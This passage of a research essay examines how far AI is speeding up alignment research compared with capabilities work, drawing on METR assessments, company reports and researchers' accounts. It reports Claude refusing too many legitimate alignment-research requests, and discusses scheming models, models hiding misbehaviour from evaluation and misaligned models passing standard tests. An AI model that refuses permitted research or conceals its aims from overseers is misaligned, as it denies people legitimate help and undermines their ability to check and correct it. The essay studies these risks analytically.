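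None of these figures measures alignment research. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic now proposes to share three measures with the public, including compute allocation. This measure would be useful for showing how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety research, but it wouldn't show how fast that research advances.

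Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) observed in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that, as of March 2026, it was still unclear whether AI helped safety teams as much as other teams. They recommended that companies track the difference, starting with evaluations and staff surveys. They also suggested that safety might gain less because it is harder to measure, especially if models try to hide their misbehaviour. An alignment team at Anthropic uses the same models and probably much the same training scripts as its colleagues, so the engineering gains should carry over, but a benchmark index can't show whether the team's questions have improved.

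The difference in speedup between capabilities and alignment research matters even if both accelerate. If capabilities advance twice as fast and alignment 1.5 times as fast, alignment researchers will have made only 75% as much progress by the time each new level of capability arrives as they would have without the speedups.

### Public records of discoveries

If AI speeds up research in general, discoveries should also arrive faster in fields that keep public records. METR looked for this in August 2026, taking January 2026 as the point when AI's effect might first become visible. AI agents collected and analysed the data. METR staff checked what they could and warn that mistakes probably remain.

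Software vulnerabilities showed the sharpest change. In cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, researchers disclosed 9 in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. In the encryption library OpenSSL, the number rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 by early August 2026, and METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of them. Many of the cURL flaws were minor, and 12 of the 15 linked to AI had the lowest severity rating. Attackers seemed to make little use of the extra flaws at first. Disclosures rose 45% in the first half of the year, while the number of flaws attackers exploited rose only 10%. But attackers often exploit a flaw only months or years after its disclosure, so it was too early to tell how many of the new ones would matter.

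METR found that mathematics research had probably accelerated, but the acceleration was hard to measure. New papers in combinatorics roughly doubled from 377 in January to 743 in July, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. A better test uses lists of open problems that mathematicians drew up before AI could help. By August 2026, AI had helped resolve all or part of three problems on such lists: the Jacobian conjecture from Stephen Smale's list, one of Ben Green's 100 problems, and half of another. METR called this weak evidence because mathematicians had been solving just under two of Green's problems a year since 2019.

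METR found no clear acceleration in progress on any of seven optimisation problems, including the nanoGPT speedrun, the chess program Stockfish and the compression of a fixed sample of Wikipedia. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a change in that rate. When METR looked, nobody had improved the compression record since October 2023.

The flat records were surprising because a program can score most of these problems, and agents do well on such tasks. METR suggests several explanations. Companies have spent heavily on finding vulnerabilities and may have spent far less on chess programs. Some kinds of problem may suit language models better. Laboratories may keep their best algorithmic discoveries to themselves. The Anthropic assessment makes this last explanation more plausible, since it points to much faster algorithmic progress inside one company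 during the same months.

All of these records count answers to questions that people had already asked. When Anthropic took on the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, a staff member who is not a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR tracked no comparable record for alignment, and even a list of open problems would not have included new framings such as emergent misalignment.

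## What researchers say AI does for their work

There is no public record of how fast alignment research moves, so the most direct evidence comes from the researchers themselves. They see parts of the job that no benchmark covers, including how they chose a question. But they can also badly misjudge their own speed, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did.

### A forecast from 2024

Before agents could do much research, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D* about their work and how much of it AI would take over within five years. All eight expected AI to automate mainly implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than forming hypotheses or analysing results. Two thought that agents would carry out whole experiments from a plain-language description, which could cover half or more of their current work. Two others expected only modest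 help. One interviewee called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

Their reasons had a lot to do with how long each part of the work takes. Planning a research direction takes relatively little time, but it requires new ideas and largely determines whether a project is worth doing. Writing code takes far longer. Epoch AI, which published the interviews, describes hypotheses as fast and implementation as time-consuming, but considers both crucial. If that is right, AI could save researchers most of their hours while leaving the most important decisions to them.

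Epoch AI has since tried to make such forecasts easier to check. Its *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the job into more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Each task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how much current AI automates it. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of it and reviews everything. At 3, it does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI's staff estimated the ratings themselves and call them quite subjective. The list is especially detailed for tasks that need some research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will do these well.

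### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI soon sorted its own researchers' use of coding agents into Epoch AI's categories, in *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026. Anthropic had described its own research in *When AI builds itself* in June. Together, the two accounts allow a rough check of the 2024 forecast.

| Part of the work | What Owen's interviews suggested | What the companies reported in 2026 |
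|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Harder to automate | A "minimal fraction" of agents' output at OpenAI, where people still set priorities |
| Writing code | Easier | Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May |
| Debugging | Easier | Fewer researchers at OpenAI ask other teams for technical help, and one team has stopped holding help sessions |
| Monitoring training runs | Easier | A notable rise in agents' output at OpenAI since January |
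| Analysing results | Harder | People at Anthropic still have the advantage in judging which results to trust |

The interviewees correctly predicted the order in which AI would progress on research tasks, and the optimists among them more accurately predicted the pace. Based on the companies' descriptions, coding would now rate a 3 or 4 on Epoch AI's scale, and choosing research directions would rate a 1 or 2.

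The share of output is a poor measure of planning, though. Planning would be a small fraction of the text even if agents were very good at it, because a suggestion that redirects a project may take one sentence, while a program can run to thousands of lines. OpenAI's statement that people decide which ideas and results to pursue is better evidence, although it doesn't cover where the ideas came from.

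Most of OpenAI's other figures measure activity, which can include work on experiments that fail. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June they had run for less total time than humans worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of model output a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but researchers had much more computing power than the year before.

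OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, however, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This doesn't contradict the announcement, since human interns need guidance too, but the time saved depends heavily on whether stepping in takes a minute or an afternoon.

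Anthropic's main figure for researchers comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, in which the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would with no AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. One employee said that people come up with the ideas, and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times as fast.

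Two of Anthropic's internal tests compare the two kinds of work more directly. In one, which has a fixed score, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of these speedups depends on how slow the original program was, but the gap between Mythos Preview and a person is still large.

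The other test measures judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's step better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

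That looks like a win for the models until one remembers that the researcher had chosen badly in every case. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If q is the share of a researcher's decisions that are detours, a model with these two success rates would beat the researcher more often than not only if:

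0.64q + 0.20(1 − q) > 0.5

This requires q to be above 0.68, so the researcher would have to go wrong in more than two-thirds of all decisions. A model could still give a useful second opinion during a detour, but researchers usually don't know when they are on one. The improvement from 51% to 64% in five months may matter more than either figure. Even so, the test covers the next step in an investigation already under way, which is much easier than choosing what to investigate.

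Both companies sell the agents they are describing. The Next Web raised this problem about an earlier report on Codex, in which OpenAI said that median use in its research department had grown 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. Heavy use inside the company that makes the product is weak evidence of its value, and no third party had verified the figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, complains more broadly that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. METR's assessment of Anthropic has since improved on this a little.

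The details that make the companies' products look weaker are easier to believe. OpenAI had no commercial reason to point out how little planning its agents do, and Anthropic disclosed the 20% result itself, in a footnote to its account. Neither company reports alignment research separately, so their figures mostly cover work on making models more capable.

### Accounts from alignment researchers

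*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) is one of the most detailed accounts from inside an alignment team. David Africa, who later graded the personas paper in the shadow evaluations, wrote it in March 2026, when GPT-5.4 Pro was among the strongest models. He divides the work into four kinds: carrying out a specified task, open-ended technical work, formalisation, and strategic judgement.

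Africa expected AI to take over nearly all specified tasks within 6 to 12 months. These tasks include running a standard set of tests on a new model and building a published safety protocol from its specification. He advised his colleagues to stop hiring and funding people mainly for such work.

Formalisation means turning a vague worry into a precise question that someone can study. Africa thought most of his team's research programmes were stuck at this step, and three of the five were explicitly still looking for the right questions. A model could suggest twenty ways to formalise a problem, but a person would have to recognise which one captured the original worry. Africa guessed that exchanging ideas with AI in this way might give a twofold improvement, and he expected no bigger change within 18 months.

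One of his examples is whether to treat a model's persona as a stable state that it tends to return to, as a hidden factor behind its behaviour, or as a cluster in its internal activity. Each framing would lead to different experiments. Later that year, the agent in the shadow evaluation handled a very similar choice poorly, which fits Africa's prediction well.

Africa's twofold figure deserves more caution, because it is a guess and he calls the quantitative evidence on formalisation thin. It is close to the speed-up that Nadgir and colleagues measured by timing people as they reproduced published results, so if he is right, AI might help about as much with formulating problems as with reproducing results. He also says that Claude hindered alignment research by refusing too many legitimate requests for help with it.

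Agents are already part of everyday work in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports that all its researchers and engineers use AI tools daily. It distinguishes developer agents, which write software, from experimenter agents, which run experiments to discover something. The output of experimenter agents can be harder to check, because an experiment can run without errors and still give a misleading result, while broken software often fails visibly.

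In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, the researcher Chenhao Tan said that ordinary tools such as Claude Code and Gemini could now search for a particular circuit, a group of components that together perform some function. In his description, a researcher still says what to look for and in which model. Tan thought that by 2025 the difficulty had moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their output.

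Theorists have had less help. Agent foundations is a branch of alignment research that tries to define concepts such as agency and optimisation mathematically, without reference to any particular AI system. In a forum discussion that began in March 2026, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, one researcher reported that a colleague tried to give a model a task at least once a day on average. The models worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding known facts relevant to the problem. Occasionally they combined several such facts into a technically dense but conceptually simple proof. For anything new they were "almost always useless" and produced relevant-sounding words that made no sense together.

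The same researcher was much happier with the models' code. Even before Claude Fable came out, Claude Code had begun to speed up the pair's programming dramatically, though its taste was mediocre and it still needed supervision. When someone asked whether Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol helped more with new ideas, one reply was that it was too early to tell, though both were clearly better at what earlier models already did fairly well.

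AI is also helping with the mathematics of some conceptual work. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory*, posted in October 2026 by a fellow of the alignment training programme MATS, models a person's present and future selves as players in a game who can reach a bad outcome together. The author acknowledges "substantial AI assistance" with the mathematics. The post extends a model of self-sabotage from the author's previous post, so at least part of its framing existed before this project began.

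Clear first-hand claims that a model supplied a framing are rare. Africa's lists of possible formalisations come close, but he expects a person to choose among them. AI may be more likely to help with framings indirectly, by making new ideas easier to test. The machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, quoted in a February post by Willison (2026), used to explore a new idea by putting together a clumsy test himself or asking a student to run a short experiment. With Claude Code, he gets a first answer with almost no human effort and a few days of computing.

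The same thing could help alignment researchers a lot, although Papailiopoulos was not writing about alignment. People who can check with little effort whether a question is worth pursuing can try stranger ones. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment partly because they asked a model to rate its own alignment, the sort of question few people would spend a week on. Easier tests give researchers more chances to find something like this by chance, provided they still look closely at the answers.

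### Plenty of ideas and too little checking

People in other sciences describe nearly the opposite problem. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that agents have made ideas easy to generate, while testing them remains slow and expensive.

The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how certain superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before the team had published its answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's research agent. Within two days it returned five possible explanations, and the one it ranked first matched the team's answer. Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's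 drugs worked and neither of Peltz's did.

The developer chose these successes, and five drugs are far too few to compare a person with an agent. But the successes show that an agent can sometimes produce a hypothesis that an expert considers worth testing. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the Co-Scientist project, warns that one invented claim on the tenth page can invalidate everything else, and that finding it may take a specialist. In mathematics, Thang Luong expects "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

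This is compatible with Africa's complaint that good questions are scarce. Penadés and Peltz each gave Co-Scientist a problem they already understood well, and it suggested answers. Several of Africa's research programmes, however, still lacked a problem to solve. The Google DeepMind mathematician Alex Davies can imagine a similar division of labour, in which machines make discoveries and mathematicians try to understand them and decide which questions to pursue next.

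Alignment researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, and the agents in Chen and colleagues' study could test a method in about half an hour. The slow part for the researchers is deciding what a result means. Anthropic reports a version of this problem too, with human code review now a bottleneck and staff coming up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. Africa had heard a more worrying view from Google DeepMind, that evaluating alignment may be fundamentally harder than achieving it. If so, more proposed solutions won't help much until someone finds better ways to tell which of them work.

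### How self-reports go wrong

To report a speed-up, a researcher has to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI. This gets harder every year, as fewer people remember how long things used to take. The answers also depend on the baseline. Anthropic's poll compared Mythos Preview with no AI, while someone who calls a new model a big improvement is usually comparing it with last year's model.

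People also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. This may help explain why the 349 technical workers in METR's survey, 71 of them researchers, reported a larger gain in speed than in value. One of METR's examples is an interactive dashboard for exploring data. Suppose a researcher would need eight hours to build the dashboard by hand but only 20 minutes with AI, and having it is worth one hour of her time. She can truthfully report that AI made her 24 times as fast, but the net value to her is only 40 minutes of her time.

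Enthusiasts are probably overrepresented in forum posts and company accounts, since people who find agents useful use them more and have more to say about them. In trials, enthusiasm can instead make AI look less useful, because developers leave out the tasks AI would help with most. In METR's (2026) follow-up trial, 30% to 50% of developers said they had done this, even though they were paid $50 an hour.

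Unfavourable opinions go out of date, and a theorist who gets nonsense from one model has little reason to test the next one carefully. In the discussion of agent foundations, one participant saw no significant difference with the newer models but admitted to getting lazy about testing them.

Researchers' comparisons of how much AI helps with different tasks in their own work are more reliable than the speed-ups they report. When a researcher finds a model excellent at code and useless for new ideas, general enthusiasm or scepticism about AI can't easily explain the difference. Pride might, because researchers have good reason to hope that AI can't replace their judgement. Blind reviews like those of Si and colleagues guard against this bias, but researchers describing their own work always know which ideas were theirs.

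## Why checkable work moved first and whether framing will follow

Agents do much better at reproducing results and raising scores than at formulating problems. The usual explanation is that a program can check the first two. Easy checks help developers train a model, help the model work on a task, and help people decide whether to use the result.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task repeatedly, and each update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), says the model must be able to start afresh, make many attempts, and get an automatic score for each one. Research tasks vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

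| Task | Fresh start | Many attempts | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning published code | Yes | Yes, at about $2 each | Yes |
| Proving a stated conjecture | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a proof checker |
| Reducing a known alignment failure | Yes | Yes, at about half an hour each | Partly, since a score can rise without making the model safer |
| Proposing a framing | Only for the proposal, since the field reacts to it once | No, because a fair verdict can take years | No |

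A score also helps after training, because an agent can keep trying until something works. Suppose one attempt in 20 is good. With a perfect checker, 60 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one good result, and the agent knows which one it is. But suppose a judge accepts a share a of the good attempts and a share b of the bad ones. If a share p of all attempts is good, then:

share of accepted attempts that are good = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

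If 5% of attempts are good, and the judge accepts 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, only 17% of the accepted attempts are good. A thousand more attempts would leave that share at 17% and give people a longer list to sort through. If the judge accepted only 1% of the bad attempts, the share would rise to 81%.

The time AI saves people also depends on how long its work takes to check. A researcher can confirm a reproduced number in minutes, but may have to think about a proposed framing for days, and run experiments on it, before knowing whether it was worth reading.

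### Rival explanations

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person years or decades, if the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. Because these tasks have both properties, success on them can't show which one matters more. A commenter on the post suggests another reason for the success, which is that such projects are easy to split up and delegate. The commenter would expect less from AI on work that is hard to hand to a large team with little context. Problem formulation is probably hard to delegate in this way.

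Mathematics helps to separate these explanations. Cotra thinks most long human projects are really many shorter tasks, with the possible exception of a mathematician struggling with a hard conjecture for a year before a breakthrough. AI has since settled several famous conjectures that needed new ideas and were hard to split up, but whose answers mathematicians could check. Easy delegation may still explain much of AI's success with large software projects, but AI can evidently succeed without it when the results are easy to check.

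Lack of time is a weaker explanation. Owen's interviewees said that planning a research direction takes relatively little time, and the agents in the shadow evaluations stopped with money left over. More time would help an agent follow up a framing, but probably wouldn't help it find one.

Poor long-term memory is more plausible, because noticing that a result is odd, as Betley's team did, requires knowing what to expect. Wen and colleagues tried three ways for agents to share findings, and copying everything into each agent's workspace worked best. Agents could then come across results they would not have known to search for. But agents with no assigned directions still converged on a few approaches, so sharing findings doesn't produce variety by itself.

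Models that mostly imitate the dominant literature would produce this crowding. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of ideas in advance, the ideas clustered around a few directions such as self-training, and extra rounds of sampling and debate reduced the problem without removing it. However, models that learned from the mathematical literature have also refuted conjectures that many mathematicians believed. An unusual attempt that works in mathematics is clearly a success, but people have to be persuaded that an unusual alignment framing matters, so a familiar proposal is safer. Models may therefore imitate partly because their proposals are poorly checked.

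The alternative explanation that is hardest to rule out is that few people have seriously tried to get models to produce framings. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith points out that AI is generally much better at tasks on which developers have spent a lot of effort, including on scaffolds, interfaces and training details. Companies have put that effort into code and mathematics. *-Cohesive Rings* (2026) hints at what more effort might achieve. The post is about a mathematical concept that its author says "was not invented by a human", though the author helped the model and picked out its better examples. The author gives a 95% chance that by 2030 a reasonable journal will publish a pure mathematics paper on a topic chosen by an AI.

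One selected case can't show how often models produce a useful concept. It does suggest that a patient person can get one, and that the person's selection is important. Nobody has a score for that selection, so the lack of effort and the lack of checking are hard to separate. A company could try paying experts to grade thousands of framings and training a model on the grades. If that worked, it would suggest that the lack of effort had mattered more than it now seems.

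### Variety instead of taste

Wen and colleagues question whether agents need research taste at all. They argue that if taste only means choosing directions that turn out well, a sufficiently varied set of attempts might work just as well. They also distrust elegance as a guide, because estimating how likely each label is to be correct sounds elegant but can do worse than simply training a model on its own answers.

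The argument is convincing for problems like those Wen and colleagues studied, where a test takes hours and returns a number. Even for these problems, a variety of ideas was not quite enough. They compare their agents with evolutionary search, which changes ideas at random and keeps those that score well. If a promising idea fails because training became unstable, such a search may drop the whole direction, while an agent can read the logs, fix the setting and try again. Telling a bad idea from a badly executed one takes some judgement, though perhaps not what most researchers mean by taste.

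The argument fails for framings for now because the tests are too slow and the judges too unreliable. Researchers who rated safety proposals for the TASTE benchmark initially agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. A thousand varied framings would contain more good ones than ten, but with judges this unreliable, researchers would have to try out most of the thousand to find the good ones.

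Wen and colleagues' second reason for optimism is that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision could be used on problems that have no score. People would act as the weak teacher by giving unreliable opinions about which framings are promising, and the method would draw out whatever better judgement the model already had. The agents' best method is far from general, as it worked much less well on code.

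The step to framings is also larger than the step from chat answers to code. The researchers had correct labels for both chat answers and code, but nobody has them for a framing until years later. The method works best when the teacher's mistakes are scattered, because the student is then less likely to learn them. If researchers share a bias, such as a preference for fashionable ideas, the student may learn it too. The student must also already have better judgement than its teachers, and the TASTE results give little reason to expect that of today's models.

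### Carlsmith's case for starting with experiments

Carlsmith divides research into improving a metric, normal science and conceptual research, according to how people can check the work. He credits the success of fields like physics and biology to experiments that keep correcting people's ideas and to mathematics that others can verify. People have neither when they judge conceptual research, and in philosophy or political debate they often go on disagreeing.

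His aim is an AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He proposes to reach it in this order:

1. Automate experimental alignment research. Researchers can look inside a model, change it and rerun an experiment within hours, which biologists can't do with a brain.
2. Use a great deal of this automated work to improve the ways people evaluate AI, such as debates between models or studies of how training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones.
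3. Use the improved methods to judge, and then to automate, conceptual research.

The second step is the most important, and Carlsmith suggests ways to test it. Developers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities could reach those results with its help. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and check whether people catch more of them with AI assistance. In both cases someone knows the right answer, so the experiments can show whether the method works before anyone relies on it for questions without known answers.

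Carlsmith argues that the plan need not be circular. People could build an AI physicist without first doing a lot of physics themselves, he says, so they may not need good concepts to build an AI that produces them. He is less sure that experiments alone will be enough, because someone has to combine many results into a judgement that the AI is safe, and he regards that as partly conceptual work.

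Carlsmith's categories also suggest that AI will produce some framings sooner than others. He counts relativity as normal science, despite the conceptual leap it required, because physicists could test its predictions. He lists the discovery of emergent misalignment as experimental work for the same reason. Agents may soon be able to propose and test framings like these, because an experiment can quickly show whether the effect exists, even if its importance takes longer to judge. A new account of how a future superintelligence might deceive its developers can't be tested this way, so AI help with that kind of framing will be much harder to trust.

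### Will skill at checkable tasks carry over?

Some people expect models trained on enough checkable tasks to become good at other tasks without any special method. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute cite an interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for this view, but they are sceptical of it. They note that models write well, but that developers could train for this using human feedback because people can usually recognise good writing. They worry about tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

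Models' steady improvement at rating philosophical arguments is some evidence for the optimists. But experts tend to agree on those ratings, so Bowkis and colleagues could reply that people can supervise this task too. Skill at proposing research ideas may also grow unnoticed, as *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* suggests, so models may eventually be able to find new framings. That doesn't show that the skill is growing now, though, and researchers can't rely on an ability nobody has measured.

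Carlsmith sees a danger in the optimistic scenario. If judgement emerges only after much more training on checkable tasks, the first models to have it may also be capable enough to scheme, that is, to covertly pursue their own aims. People could then get help with conceptual work only from models they had more reason to distrust.

### Errors that nobody catches

Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about what happens once agents take over judgements that people can't check well. At some point a developer has to estimate how likely its next model is to be scheming, and the agents' research would supply much of the evidence. Even if no agent is scheming, the estimate can go wrong because individual papers contain mistakes or because people combine sound papers badly.

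Reviewers may miss more mistakes in agents' work than in people's, for several reasons. If developers train agents to win human approval, the mistakes that remain will be the ones people tend not to notice. Agents also make mistakes that people rarely would. For example, an agent might reveal to a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, across far more papers than anyone has time to read.

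Combining the papers is difficult even if each one is correct. Suppose a developer starts with a 50% chance that its next model is scheming, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers show nothing. The chance of scheming is then:

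0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

That is 5%, about fifty times as high. A framing is often a shared assumption of this kind, so a wrong one can mislead people even when every experiment based on it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about measures such as performance gap recovered, which people now design and agents try to raise. If agents begin to design the measures too, a hidden flaw in one will carry over into all the research that uses it.

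People make these mistakes too. For example, researchers kept reporting emergent misalignment as a single rate until others eventually proposed a replacement. Such slow correction is good enough in most sciences, but Bowkis and colleagues think it may not be for very capable AI, because a developer could release a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake. They accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to spot, so their argument is only a weak reason to keep agents away from framing today. It is a strong reason to find out how good agents' judgement is before their framings support decisions about much more capable models.

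### Mathematics as a comparison

Mathematics shows what can happen to a field when AI becomes very good at answering its questions. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems at once. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) describes one of them, the construction of a "non-sofic" group, as among the most important open problems in group theory. He notes that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved by then were settled by counterexamples. A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, followed in September. In *Mathematics and AI*, the Oxford computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg (2026) reports that a single prompt can now solve some problems she had tried and failed to solve.

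People had posed all of these problems. Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao and 24 other Fields medalists protested in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. They added that years of training traditionally taught people to ask new questions as well as produce answers.

Tao (2026) explains in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that counting solved problems used to be a fair proxy for progress, because a mathematician who solved a hard problem usually invented a technique that others learned, taught and applied elsewhere. AI can produce a solution without giving mathematicians a technique to learn and reuse. Tao describes five stages for a result: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the textbooks. AI has greatly sped up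 the first two stages, and he expects unread proofs to pile up before the later ones.

Not every leading mathematician agrees. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Gowers says that many mathematicians, including him, care most about solving problems and value understanding as a means to that. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they don't fully understand. The other respondent, M. Levent Doğan, asks why anyone should assume that AI will master proofs but stay poor at everything else.

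Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, has imagined an oracle that can settle any statement but can't make definitions. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes his description of a mathematician who at once asks it a thousand questions. This is close to a world in which AI does all the fixed-goal research and people supply the framings. Tsimerman, who has joined OpenAI to work on AI safety, may not expect this division of labor to last, because he also predicts that AI will be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years.

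Alignment researchers have more reason than mathematicians to insist on understanding, because it is part of how they check that a model is aligned. A proof checker can confirm a theorem that nobody understands, and engineers can then use it safely. Nothing comparable can confirm that a model is aligned. Models with conditional misalignment, for example, passed the standard tests.

### What people gain and lose by handing over replications

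Wen and colleagues hope that agents will free researchers for vaguer and riskier projects. That would help most where people lack good questions, as in several of Africa's research programmes. But if choosing a direction takes little time, doubling the hours available for it won't double the number of good framings. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight (2026) describes a similar limit in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*. AI often does hours of his mathematics in minutes, but he estimates that he is only about 50% more productive, partly because he still has to come up with theorems and understand the results.

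The larger gain may come from better information. Researchers often want to know how much progress an approach would make with a given amount of computing power, or which methods usually fail, but few have the resources to find out. Wen and colleagues suggest giving such questions to agents. Agents also record every failed attempt, which published papers usually leave out, and a pattern among failures can lead to a new question.

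However, doing replications by hand may be how researchers learn to ask good questions. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that nobody gains a deep understanding by passively receiving results, and that people without it can't work out what they need to know. He says that when non-mathematicians pose a mathematical question, it usually isn't the one whose answer would help them most. As a young man, Tao learned how the mathematician Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through his difficult papers. He worries that AI-written proofs are too smooth, because they hide which steps were hard. An agent's tidy report of a replication could also hide the hard steps.

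The history of emergent misalignment gives Cohn some support. Betley's team found the effect while working on something else, and Rao and colleagues found the flaw in their first result by looking closely at their own data. But these are only the successes, and both depended on reading what the models wrote. Neither shows that the researchers also had to write the training code, and fixing a script that crashes doesn't teach anyone much about alignment.

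Researchers could sensibly leave software repair and repeated runs to agents, but predict the result beforehand, choose the controls and read a good sample of the raw answers themselves. Newcomers probably need to do more by hand, since they can't yet tell which details matter. If research groups follow Africa's advice and stop hiring people mainly for well-specified tasks, they will have to find other ways to give newcomers that experience. Goldberg similarly fears that AI may leave young people in mathematics no room to develop into the field's future leaders.

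Nobody seems to have measured what alignment researchers lose by delegating. A training programme could test this by randomly assigning its fellows to replicate a paper by hand or with an agent. The paper would have a known flaw, such as the difference in answer length that misled Rao and colleagues at first. The programme could then count how many fellows in each group notice the flaw, and experts who don't know which group each fellow was in could compare the questions the fellows propose next.
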